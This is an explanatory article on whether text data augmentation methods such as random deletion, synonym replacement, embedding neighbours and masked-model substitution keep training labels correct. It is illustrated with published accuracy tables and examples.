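# Label preservation in text data augmentation: synonym replacement, token deletion and LLM-generated variants

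## What it means for an edit to preserve a label

Text data augmentation creates extra training examples for a language-processing system by altering, rewriting or imitating examples that people have already labelled. It is most often used for text classification. A labelled classification dataset pairs each text with the category that a person chose for it, such as a film review with the label "negative" or an email with the label "spam". A classifier is a program that assigns one of those categories to a new text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels.

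People augment because labelled text is scarce. Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Can vectors read minds better than experts?*, used 11,311 answers from children to questions about what characters think and feel. Researchers had to run the test sessions in person, and trained raters had to score every answer 0, 1 or 2. The shortage is often worse in some classes than in others. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) gives the example of emergency services that want a classifier for messages about a crisis. Few messages in the stream concern the crisis, and the people qualified to label them have more urgent work. Small datasets also make overfitting more likely, because a large neural network can fit a few hundred examples almost perfectly, including their accidental patterns, and then do badly on new text.

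### The assumption borrowed from images

Augmentation came to text from image recognition. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar's *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* traces it back to early networks for reading handwriting. AlexNet's developers later cropped, mirrored and recoloured photographs to make the training set for their influential image classifier 2,048 times larger. Each new picture can keep the original label because, for example, a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

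*Empowering Large Language Models for Textual Data Augmentation* (2024) states the text version in two equations:

x′ = T(x),  y′ = y

Here x is the seed example (the original labelled text), y is its label, and T is the transformation: a synonym lookup, a random deletion, or a prompt that asks a large language model (LLM) for a paraphrase. The result x′ is a variant, and training uses the seeds and variants together. The first equation describes what the program does, but the second is an assumption, because the program copies y onto x′ and nobody checks that y is still right. An edit is label-preserving when the seed's label is still correct for the variant on the task at hand.

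Shorten and Khoshgoftaar point out that rotating or flipping an image is generally safe for telling cats from dogs but unsafe for telling a 6 from a 9, and that every image operation will change the label if applied strongly enough. An image can at least be edited slightly, for example by rotating it five degrees. Text is discrete, as Pluščec and Šnajder (2023) stress in *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP*, and changing one word can change the meaning of the whole sentence.

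### The flip rate

Write y\*(x) for the correct label of a text x, meaning the label that careful judges would settle on if they followed the task's instructions. The flip rate of an augmentation method is the probability that the edit changes it:

flip rate = P( y\*(x′) ≠ y\*(x) )

The flip rate is a probability over the choice of seed and any random choices T makes. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar call its complement, the likelihood that the label survives, "safety". If the seeds are labeled correctly, the flip rate is also the share of variants with wrong labels. Every label-preserving variant of a mislabeled seed inherits the wrong label, which is bad for the training set but isn't caused by the edit.

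One can estimate a flip rate by having people relabel a sample of variants, but people also disagree about texts that nobody has edited. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) translated English sentence pairs into Burmese and reused the English labels. To check how many labels no longer fit after translation, four bilingual annotators relabelled 100 examples in each language. On the English examples, they matched the original labels 67%, 69%, 72% and 77% of the time. Relabelling only the translations would therefore have made a good deal of ordinary disagreement look like translation error. The gap in agreement between edited and unedited texts is more informative, and in this case it was small.

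A low flip rate also doesn't make a method useful on its own, since a method that returns its input unchanged has a flip rate of zero. This happens in practice. In the comparison reported in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024), 80% of the texts produced by back-translation (translating into another language and back) were duplicates.

### Meaning and label

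Early descriptions of text augmentation did not separate preserving a text's meaning from preserving its label. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) defines augmentation as a transformation that leaves the meaning of the data unchanged. In *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing*, Li, Hou and Che (2021) instead tie validity to the task, requiring training data to keep a similar meaning for machine translation but only the same label for classification.

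An edit can change a sentence's meaning and still preserve its label. If someone swaps one company's name for another in a complaint, the sentence makes a different claim, but the sentiment label "negative" still fits. A paraphrase that most readers would accept can also make a label wrong if the label depends on wording. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP* (2021), which compares methods on 11 tasks, warns that paraphrasing works well for general text classification but may change the label when the task is to spot biased language. This is plausible because a paraphrase is likely to replace the loaded word.

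A paraphrase can also look like a light edit and still change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs revise student essays about self-driving cars, with one instruction being to fix only the grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, a small model, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A topic label would still be correct after this edit, but a label for the writer's stance might not be, because the sentence now gives a reason for the other side.

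Published validity figures can combine meaning preservation with label preservation. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, human checkers gave a single verdict on whether a variant both kept the seed's meaning and fitted its label. A variant that drifted in meaning but kept its label could therefore count as invalid, so the share of invalid variants is not necessarily the flip rate.

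### One sentence, three edits, three tasks

The seed "The film was not good" could appear in three datasets. Its label would be "negative" in a sentiment dataset and "film" in a topic dataset. In a natural language inference dataset, each example is a pair of sentences, and the label records whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If the seed came first and "It would be wrong to call the film good" came second, the label would be "entailment".

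| Edit to the seed | Variant | Sentiment label | Topic label | Entailment label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym: "good" becomes "great" | The film was not great | survives | survives | wrong, now neutral |
| Deletion of "not" | The film was good | wrong, now positive | survives | wrong, now contradiction |
| Rewrite by an LLM | The film had its moments but never quite came together | doubtful | survives | wrong, now neutral |

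"Not great" is still a complaint in everyday English, so the sentiment label holds. But the second sentence of the inference pair no longer follows, because a film can be good without being great. The deletion reverses the sentiment and turns entailment into contradiction. The invented rewrite in the last row is softer than the seed. Judges choosing only between "positive" and "negative" would probably still pick "negative", but they might well pick "mixed" if it were an option.

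All three edits preserve the topic label because it depends on one word, "film", which none of them changed. Deleting "film" would give "The was not good", which is still recognisably negative but has lost its topic. Replacing "film" with "movie" in both sentences of the pair would preserve all three labels. A flip rate therefore applies only to the combination of method, task and dataset on which it was measured, and a rate measured on topic labels does not show how often the same method will change entailment labels.

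### Four kinds of damage

The simplest way an edit can fail to preserve a label is by changing the correct label to a different one. For example, deleting "not" can turn a negative review positive, and Bayer and colleagues describe a randomly inserted "not" that inverts a sentence's meaning. The harm comes from keeping the old label with the new text. *FlipDA* (2021) describes people making the smallest possible edit that changes the label and then storing the new label with the new text, which yields a good training example.

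An edit can also leave a text that deserves no label at all. Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, call it unrealistic to assume that every transformation preserves the class of every data point, and they propose something weaker. In their version, a transformed item either keeps its class or falls into a "null class" of things outside the distribution of interest:

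y(T(x)) ∈ { y(x), y∅ }

Ratner's weaker assumption is that an edit may make an example unrecognisable, moving it to a null class, but won't move it to another real class. The intuition comes from pictures, where clumsy edits often make a plane unrecognisable but almost never turn it into a car. Ratner and colleagues also report gains from their method on a text task, but the assumption looks too generous for text. Kovatchev and colleagues had two experts rescore 165 variants from each of seven methods. One method replaced up to two words with their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a table that represents words as vectors. Only 68% of those variants kept their score, and 17% were too incoherent to score at all; one child's answer had become "so telling does'nt get told his". The remaining 15% or so were readable but deserved a different score. Counting the null class as a label, the flip rate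 was 32%, and nearly half of those flips were between real classes, which the assumption rules out. Adding an opening phrase such as "I think that" preserved 96% of scores.

An edit can leave a text readable but make its label doubtful, so that competent judges would disagree about it. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar suggest that a label such as [0.5, 0.5] would suit such a case and could even teach a model when to be unsure, but refining the label of every variant takes a lot of work. Fine-grained labels seem especially vulnerable. Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, note that earlier work on positive-or-negative sentiment found losses of only 2–3% after translation. They translated English tweets with graded depression labels into Bengali and Greek and compared the original labels with new ones. Across six translation systems, the label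 "severe" survived in 76–89% of cases and "mild" in only 46–59%. The new labels came mostly from a majority vote of three LLMs, so these rates reflect disagreement between labellers as well as damage from translation. Such disagreement less easily explains the gap between the classes, though mild cases are presumably also the hardest to label in the original tweets.

The last kind of damage affects tasks that label individual words instead of the whole text. Named entity recognition, which finds names and sorts them into types, gives each word a tag. In "European Union", "European" is tagged B-ORG, for the beginning of an organisation's name, and "Union" is tagged I-ORG, for its continuation. Words outside any name are tagged O. *MELM* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when a language model replaces both words in "European Union". The model could produce "Washington has",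 which fits the sentence but leaves "has" tagged as part of an organisation's name.

Rules can repair some of this damage. *An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition* (2020) gives the first word of a multi-word synonym the B tag and the other words the I tag. Paraphrases are harder to repair because the names move. Zhou and colleagues note that back-translation depends on separate word-alignment software to carry the tags across, and that this software makes errors. The method in *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) has an LLM write a new tag sequence for each variant instead of carrying the tags over.

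Question answering has a similar weakness, since the label is often a stretch of the passage that answers the question. *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing* (2026) reports a manual check in which 89 of 100 question-answering variants still had a supported answer to a sensible question. For summarisation, 96 of 100 variants still had a label sentence that captured the document's main topic or an important part of it.

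### Why nothing raises an alarm

An edit can make a label wrong without causing an error message. The variant's label is copied from a real example, so it is on the permitted list and has the right format. The training program compares the classifier's answer with this stored label and adjusts the classifier's parameters accordingly. It has no access to the correct label, y\*, so it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a hard example.

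*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a blog post, uses an augmentation bug as one example of how neural network training "fails silently". A programmer mirrors the training images but forgets to swap the labels that depend on left and right. The network may still work pretty well, because it can learn to detect mirrored images and mirror its predictions to match. The usual symptom is a model that performs slightly worse than it should, which has many possible causes.

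Programs can detect some labeling errors when each word has its own tag. If a replacement has more words than the original, there are more words than tags, and most programs will stop. Replacing "European Union" with "Washington has" doesn't change the number of words, so the error goes undetected and "has" keeps the tag meant for "Union".

People can catch what the program misses, but only if they read the variants. Fluent variants are harder to catch because a polished paraphrase with the opposite stance doesn't look broken the way a sentence with a missing noun does. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how well LLMs notice small changes of meaning, such as a change in how often or how certainly something happens. Four models judged an altered sentence alone, and then judged a broader rewrite of the passage that contained the same sentence word for word. They wrongly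 approved the change more often in the broader rewrite, by 23 to 60 percentage points. A short checklist of the commitments to compare reduced false approvals by 24 to 76 points.

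## Deleting, inserting and moving words at random

The easiest way to make a variant is to change a few words of the seed at random and keep its label. The best-known recipe is Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), a set of general-purpose edits for text classification that Wei and Zou (2019) proposed. It uses WordNet, a large English synonym dictionary, but needs no trained model.

### The algorithm

EDA makes each variant by applying one of four operations to the seed:

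- **Synonym replacement:** pick n words that are not stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and replace each with a random synonym.
- **Random insertion:** find a synonym of a random word in the sentence that is not a stop word and insert it at a random position. Do this n times.
- **Random swap:** pick two words at random and exchange their positions. Do this n times.
- **Random deletion:** go through the sentence and remove each word with probability p.

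One parameter, α, sets the strength of all four. For a sentence of l words,

n = αl,  p = α

so α is roughly the share of words that change. Wei and Zou tie n to length because a long sentence can absorb more noise and still keep its label. They recommend weaker edits and more variants when data is scarce:

| Seeds in the training set | α | Variants per seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.05 | 16 |
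| 2,000 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 5,000 or more | 0.1 | 4 |

The running example is a line from a film review, "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life". Deleting words at random turned it into "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life".

Wei and Zou's code differs slightly from the formulas. In their public repository, *eda nlp*, they note that every variant gets at least one edit, however small α is. At α = 0.05, a seven-word sentence should get 0.35 edits but gets one, equal to 14% of its words. Deletion is an exception because the code decides separately whether to delete each word, and may delete none. The code also removes everything except letters before it starts, so "2 out of 10" becomes "out of" in every variant and in the stored copy of the seed.

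### The 2019 results

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in customer reviews, subjective versus objective sentences, types of question, and pros versus cons in product reviews. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, and a convolutional network, which scans short windows of words, and averaged five runs of each. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

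| Training examples | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Full set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| With EDA | 79.9 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 88.6 |

The gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.8 as the amount of real data grows. Wei and Zou expected it to be negligible for models pre-trained on large amounts of text, such as BERT. They also reported that EDA with half the training data matched ordinary training on all of it. Wang (2021), in *Linguistic Knowledge in Data Augmentation for Natural Language Processing*, calls this misleading because Wei and Zou's models stop improving much after about 20% of the data. The table shows a more modest benefit, with variants adding 3 points to training on 500 real examples, while going from 500 to 5,000 real examples added 10.

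Wei and Zou also ran each operation alone, with α from 0.05 to 0.5. Insertion gave fairly steady gains at every α. Swapping helped at α up to 0.2 and less above that. Synonym replacement helped at low α and hurt at high α. Deletion gave the largest gains at low α but severely reduced accuracy at high α. They think this is because sentences become unintelligible once half their words are gone. Wang (2022), in *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, instead argues that a sentence's sentiment often depends on a few keywords, which deletion and replacement can remove, whereas swapping and insertion keep every original word. Both explanations are plausible, and accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between them, so people would need to relabel the variants.

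### The chance of losing "not"

Suppose a seed's label depends on a single word, such as "not". Deletion removes that word from any one variant with probability p, so the chance that at least one of v deletion variants loses it is

1 − (1 − p)^v

For a training set of 500, the recommended settings are p = 0.05 and 16 variants per seed. The program makes five variants with each operation, shuffles the twenty and keeps sixteen, so about four of them come from deletion. The chance that at least one of those four loses the decisive word is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With two decisive words, the exponent doubles and the chance of losing at least one of them rises to 34%. If all 16 variants come from deletion and p = 0.1, as in some of the single-operation runs, the chance with one decisive word is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

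The resulting label noise is lower than these per-seed chances suggest. Among the deletion variants of a seed with a single decisive word, the flip rate is p. Under the recommended settings only a quarter of the variants come from deletion, so deletion gives about 1.25% of that seed's variants a wrong label. The overall rate is lower still because many seeds have no single decisive word. This is probably why deletion can help at low α even though it sometimes reverses a sentence. At α = 0.5, half of the deletion variants of a seed with a single decisive word have the wrong label.

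The published averages may come from heavier settings than the recommended ones. In *eda nlp*, the function that builds the standard augmented training sets uses a deletion probability of 0.15, and the configuration file for training both networks sets 32 variants per seed at the smallest size. About eight of those are deletion variants, which gives a 73% chance that at least one of them omits a given word.

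### Which words are decisive

Deleting a negation can make a label wrong. A sample of film reviews in *eda nlp* includes "scores no points for originality wit or intelligence", labelled "negative", which becomes praise without "no". Synonym replacement skips "no", "not" and "nor" because they are on EDA's stop list, but deletion ignores the list. Replacement can still change "can't", because the program first removes the apostrophe. The resulting "cant" is not on the stop list, and WordNet treats it as a noun meaning jargon.

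Quantifiers, words that indicate quantity, can matter as much. Deleting "few" from "Few critics liked it" leaves "critics liked it". In a task such as natural language inference, the difference between "all" and "some" can be enough to determine the label.

Deleting a head noun, the noun that names what a phrase is about, can also change the label. The question-type task sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. The answer to "What city hosted the games?" is a place, but without "city" it could be a country, a company or a television channel. Wei and Zou's example also lost its head noun. "A sad, superior human" is no longer about a comedy, so a topic label would no longer fit.

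Deletion is more likely to remove all the evidence for a label from a short text than from a long one, although any given word is no more likely to be deleted. A long review usually repeats its verdict in several places. The film-review sample also contains the short texts "it is drab" and "disjointed parody", and deleting "drab" or "disjointed" leaves nothing to suggest a negative review.

At p = 0.05, about 70% of the deletion variants of a seven-word sentence (the average length in the pros-and-cons data) are identical to the seed. Among the variants that do change, the chance of having lost one particular word is 0.05 / 0.30, or about one in six. For a 21-word sentence, the average in the subjectivity data, it is about one in thirteen. So on short texts, most deletion variants add nothing new, and the rest are more likely than α to have lost a word that the label depends on.

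Swapping and insertion keep every word but can still break a label. In "the food was good and the service bad", swapping "good" and "bad" leaves the overall verdict mixed but reverses the verdict on the food. The swap would therefore break a label in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where each label concerns one target in the sentence. *Data Augmentation in a Hybrid Approach for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2021) adapts EDA to this task by protecting the words that name the target, but still predicts that deletion will work badly because removing one word can easily change the sentiment. Li and colleagues describe an insertion method for legal documents that limits the risk by inserting only sentences from other documents with the same label.

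*Adverb Is the Key* (2024) proposes deleting only adverbs, on the grounds that they play a subsidiary role and that nouns and verbs carry the core meaning. This protects head nouns. But "not", "never" and "hardly" are usually classified as adverbs, so the rule needs an exception to keep a program from deleting negations.

### The 2019 test of whether labels survive

Wei and Zou tested whether EDA preserves labels. They trained a recurrent network on the pros-and-cons task without augmentation, then used EDA to make nine variants of each test sentence. They ran the original sentences and the variants through the network and recorded the output of its last dense layer, a short list of numbers from which the network computes its answer. They then plotted these outputs in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The variants appeared close to their originals, and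 Wei and Zou concluded that EDA mostly preserved the labels.

The map shows how the network represents a sentence, which may differ from what the sentence means. If the network has learned that "good" signals a pro but has learned nothing about "not", it will give "the battery is not good" and "the battery is good" nearly the same numbers, and the flipped variant will sit right next to its seed. The network is most likely to miss flips that depend on one small word, so the map is least reliable for these high-risk cases. The colours don't reveal the flips either, because each variant's colour comes from the seed's label.

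The code gives a stronger reason to doubt the map. The function in *eda nlp* that prepares sentences for it makes the nine variants at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, choosing one of the four operations at random each time. Deletion at 0.9 removes every word of a seven-word sentence almost half the time, and the program then returns just one of the original words. Yet in the single-operation experiments, deletion did severe damage by α = 0.5. If the map looks just as good with such variants on it, it can't be a sensitive test of whether labels are preserved.

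In an appendix, Wei and Zou acknowledge that an operation may change the class of some sentences, but they argue that deep learning is robust to a good deal of label noise.

Rahman, Yin and Wang came closer to isolating the effect of the copied label in *Data Augmentation for Text Classification with EASE*. They cut film reviews and tweets down to single sentences or single factual statements, which amounts to deleting everything else. Accuracy rose by 1.12% on average when a ready-made sentiment classifier labelled each fragment afresh, but fell by 0.50% when the fragments kept the label of the full text. Augmentation did harm in 16% of cases with new labels and 60% with copied ones. Part of this gap may arise because the tweet test set contains a neutral class that the original training set lacks, and relabelling supplied examples of it.

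### Question matching in Chinese and English

Four of EDA's five original tasks involve classifying sentiment or something close to it, and one or two remaining keywords can often be enough to determine the label. Random edits are more likely to change the correct label in question matching, where the input is a pair of questions and the label records whether they express the same intent. Any edit that changes what one question asks can turn a match into a mismatch.

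Wang (2023), in *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation*, pulls together a series of experiments on this task that also supplied the 2021 and 2022 papers, so the three are best read as one body of evidence. The program, REDA (for "revised EDA"), uses EDA's four operations plus a random mix of them, and never outputs duplicates. It edits about 20% of the words for replacement and swapping, and 10% for insertion and deletion. Each edited question then joins the other half of its pair, and the pair keeps its old label. The Chinese data has about 239,000 training pairs and the English data, from the website Quora, has 260,000. Wang trained four kinds of small network on subsets of each. Their average test accuracy, in per cent, was:

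| Data | Original pairs | No augmentation | With REDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 5,000 | 59.6 | 58.9 |
| Chinese | 10,000 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| Chinese | 50,000 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| Chinese | 100,000 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Chinese | 240,000 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| English | 10,000 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| English | 50,000 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| English | 100,000 | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| English | 150,000 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
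| English | 260,000 | 77.2 | 78.0 |

This is the reverse of the EDA pattern. Random edits hurt when data was scarce, which is when people would most want them, and helped only beyond about 50,000 Chinese or 150,000 English pairs. Some of that improvement may come from longer training. Every network made three passes over its training set, whatever the size, so those trained on augmented data took roughly nine to fifteen times as many steps as those trained without it.

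Wang also fine-tuned ERNIE-Gram, a pre-trained language model, on the Chinese data. It did worse with augmentation at every training set size, falling from 78.7% to 77.5% with 5,000 pairs and from 87.4% to 85.7% with all the pairs.

Wang suspects false matches, meaning edited pairs that no longer match but still carry the label "match". Most errors should indeed be of this kind, because a random edit can easily make two equivalent questions differ but will seldom make two different ones equivalent. A model trained on such pairs should predict too many matches, as ERNIE-Gram did. On the full data its precision (the share of its predicted matches that were real) fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, while its recall (the share of real matches that it found) stayed at about 96%. The small networks fit this explanation less well. With 10,000 English pairs they show the same pattern, but with 5,000 Chinese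 pairs both precision and recall fell.

Applied one at a time, the edits produced gains only at around 100,000 pairs. Wang tested this with 605 models, covering eleven training sizes, five kinds of model, and each operation with and without a language filter. Wang rejects the explanation that REDA's ban on duplicates, which forces every variant to differ from its seed, was to blame, because the edits failed even with a substantial number of original pairs and only one variant per text from each operation.

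A second version of the program added a language filter. It generated at least twenty times as many candidates as it needed and kept those that read most naturally, judging by how often their short word sequences occur in a large corpus. The filter did improve the text. When Wang added a random word to a question and had each program delete one, the filtered version recovered the original 39% of the time and the plain version 16%. Classifier accuracy, however, did not differ significantly between the two. This makes sense because a fluency filter removes garbled variants but not fluent ones whose label has flipped, and "the film was good" is as natural as "the film was not good".

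### Inserting only punctuation

An Easier Data Augmentation (AEDA; Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) inserts only punctuation. It picks a random number between one and a third of the sentence's length and inserts that many marks at random positions, drawing each from a set of six: full stop, semicolon, question mark, colon, exclamation mark and comma. All the words stay in their original order, so "not" still comes before "good".

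They reran EDA on the same five tasks with EDA's own network code and 16 variants per seed. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training examples | 500 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Full set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 75.0 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| With EDA | 76.8 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| With AEDA | 78.2 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 88.4 |

EDA helped at 500 examples and hurt at every larger size, which contradicts the 2019 averages. Some of the disagreement comes from the setup. Wei and Zou recommend 8 variants per seed at 2,000 examples and 4 beyond that, while Karimi and colleagues used 16 throughout, with their own train/test split. The comparison is therefore fairer to EDA at 500 examples than at larger sizes. Even at 500, inserting punctuation alone gained 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for EDA. It seems that much of the benefit of random edits comes from disturbing the input a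 little, which makes overfitting harder, and that a program can do this without deleting or replacing anything.

Karimi and colleagues did not have people relabel the variants, so AEDA's flip rate is unknown. It is presumably low, but punctuation can change meaning, as when "No film was better this year" becomes "No! film was better this year". Rahman and colleagues object that stray question marks and full stops break up the sentence structure that newer pre-trained models rely on. In their tests on such models, AEDA and EDA both scored slightly below no augmentation on three of four sentiment datasets.

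## Replacing words with synonyms

Synonym replacement looks safer than deletion because the new word is supposed to mean the same as the old one, but such words are hard to find. Kobayashi (2018) notes in *Contextual Augmentation* that very few words have exact or nearly exact synonyms. For "actor", WordNet offers "histrion", "player", "thespian" and "role player", plus "doer" and "worker" for another sense. Researchers have therefore tried several other sources, which offer more substitutes but are less certain to keep the original meaning.

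### WordNet and the wrong sense

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but many programs, including EDA, merge these lists and pick a word at random. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that says "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its only synonym in that sense is "commend". Merging the lists adds "urge" and "advocate", which are synonyms of "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something. A random draw from the three words picks the wrong sense two times out of three and can produce "I highly urge it".

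WordNet also lists words in their base form, so a replacement loses the original word's ending unless the program restores it. Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, used WordNet to make extra examples of condescending writing, and "traumatised refugees" became "shock refugees". Their fine-tuned BERT had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.528 without augmentation and 0.417 with three synonym variants per condescending example. The test covered only 105 condescending texts, and the variants also changed the balance between the classes, so wrong labels may not explain the drop. Still, synonym replacement is poorly suited to this task because condescension depends heavily on word choice.

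A synonym with the right sense can still be weaker or stronger than the original word. An analysis of classifier errors in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (Mayaleh and Mayaleh, 2026) found that synonym replacement had turned "excellent" into "good". This change keeps the label "positive" correct but could make a five-star rating wrong.

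### Neighbours in a word embedding

Word embeddings such as GloVe represent each word as a vector based on the words that tend to appear around it. A program can replace a word with one of its nearest neighbours. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Embeddings cover slang and names that WordNet lacks, and they suit languages that have plenty of text but no large thesaurus.

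Replacing a word with one that has a similar vector can reverse the meaning, because opposites appear in the same contexts. People write "an expensive hotel" and "an inexpensive hotel" in much the same places, so the two words get similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of a few words. For "east" they are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast", and for "expensive" they include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Bayer and colleagues give an example from sentiment classification, where "the movie was fantastic" becomes "the movie was horrible" and keeps its positive label.

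The text used to train the vectors also matters. Bayer and colleagues list results from one hate-speech experiment that used the same replacement method with different vectors. Vectors trained on Wikipedia raised macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) by 1.0 point, and vectors trained on hate speech lowered it by 22.7 points.

### Pushing antonyms apart

Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced, adjusts a finished embedding so that synonyms move together and antonyms move apart. It uses the distance d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w) and minimises the sum of three costs, where a prime marks an adjusted vector:

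- **Antonym cost:** max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)) for each listed antonym pair. It falls to zero once the two vectors are at least at right angles.
- **Synonym cost:** d(u′, w′) for each listed synonym pair. It falls to zero only when the vectors point the same way.
- **Preservation cost:** max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)) for each pair of words that were close neighbours originally. It stops the procedure from scattering words that the lists don't mention.

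The lists came from WordNet and a paraphrase database and contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. The vocabulary had 76,427 words, so at least two thirds of them had no listed antonym. The procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop. On SimLex-999, word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning, GloVe's rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58, compared with an average of 0.78 for individual annotators.

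Counter-fitting clearly improved the nearest neighbours of "east", which became "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". But "expensive" gained "afford" as a neighbour, and "British" gained "London" and "BBC", which are related words that could not replace the originals in a sentence. Mrkšić and colleagues also examined eight pairs that a different embedding had wrongly treated as near-synonyms. Counter-fitting corrected four of them, including "north" and "south", but not "groom" and "bride" or "breakfast" and "dinner".

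A general list of antonyms also leaves out some differences that matter for a particular task. "Chinese" and "Indian" are not antonyms, but swapping one for the other in a restaurant request changes what the customer is asking for. For their restaurant-search system, Mrkšić and colleagues therefore treated all cuisines as antonyms of one another, and did the same for price ranges. Someone augmenting a classification dataset could do this with the words that separate its classes, but would have to know those words in advance.

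### Words that fit the gap

An embedding gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence, whereas a masked language model such as BERT predicts replacements from the rest of the sentence. The program hides a word and fills the gap with one of the words the model rates likeliest. Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*, point out that if the hidden word is "good" in "this actor is good", BERT may well supply "bad" or "boring". Both fit the gap, because the remaining words don't show what the reviewer thought.

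The substitute may also be fluent but unrelated to the original word. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Data Augmentation for Emotion Classification in Low-Resource Settings* (Arora and Turcan, 2024) includes a post by someone disappointed to have only 6 eggs after fertility treatment despite having had "13 large follicles". RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, changed the 13 to 2. The sentence is still grammatical and the writer still says they feel pessimistic, so the pessimism label is probably still correct. But the change removes the reason for the disappointment, so a label for the cause of the emotion could now be wrong.

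A program can instead leave the word visible and ask the model to predict it anyway, which Chiang and Lee call reconstruction. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025) observed in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* that hiding the word tends to give substitutes that fit the context but are distant in meaning, while leaving it visible gives mostly synonyms and other forms of the same word. Their method, ConCat, gives the model two copies of the sentence, one with the word hidden and one complete. It still produced many antonyms and wrong word forms, so they added a check against WordNet.

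Larger models can also choose the replacement words. *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026) uses GPT-3.5 to replace key words in Chinese comments for a sarcasm detector, on the grounds that synonym lists give too little variety. Replacing key words may change the label, because they are the words most likely to carry the sarcasm.

### How many swaps are real synonyms

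Synonym attacks swap words until a classifier gives a wrong answer, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. They take their substitutes from the same sources as augmentation programs. Chiang and Lee studied these attacks and measured how often the substitutes are synonyms.

Chiang and Lee examined word swaps made by PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. The attack had swapped 26,600 words to fool a BERT classifier on 4,140 items from AG News. This dataset sorts news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Chiang and Lee used software to decide which sense each original word had in its sentence, and then looked up the substitute. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms for that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for another sense of the word and 3.8% changed only its form, such as its tense. An appendix gives somewhat different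 figures for the same swaps, with 16.2% matched, 73.2% mismatched and 6.7% in no category.

For embeddings and BERT, they took the words that another attack, TextFooler, had replaced in AG News items and collected 30 candidates for each word from each source. The average make-up of the 30 was:

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the same word | Anything else |
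| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter-fitted GloVe | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting removed the antonyms, but only about one in 30 of the remaining candidates was a synonym, and usually for the wrong sense of the word. For "private" in a headline about a private team launching a rocket, the candidates included "confidentiality", "undercover" and "soldier". Taking fewer candidates might raise the proportion of good ones, but attackers seldom do this because their attacks then succeed less often. People augmenting data don't have that reason to keep a long list.

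### What the filters miss

A poor list would matter less if a filter could remove the bad candidates. Chiang and Lee tested three common filters.

One filter rejects a substitute whose word vector is too far from the original's. Its ability to separate right-sense synonyms from each type of bad swap was scored on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 on antonyms, at least 0.90 on random words and 0.63 on wrong-sense synonyms. On other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, worse than chance, because a form like "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A stricter threshold would therefore favour ungrammatical swaps.

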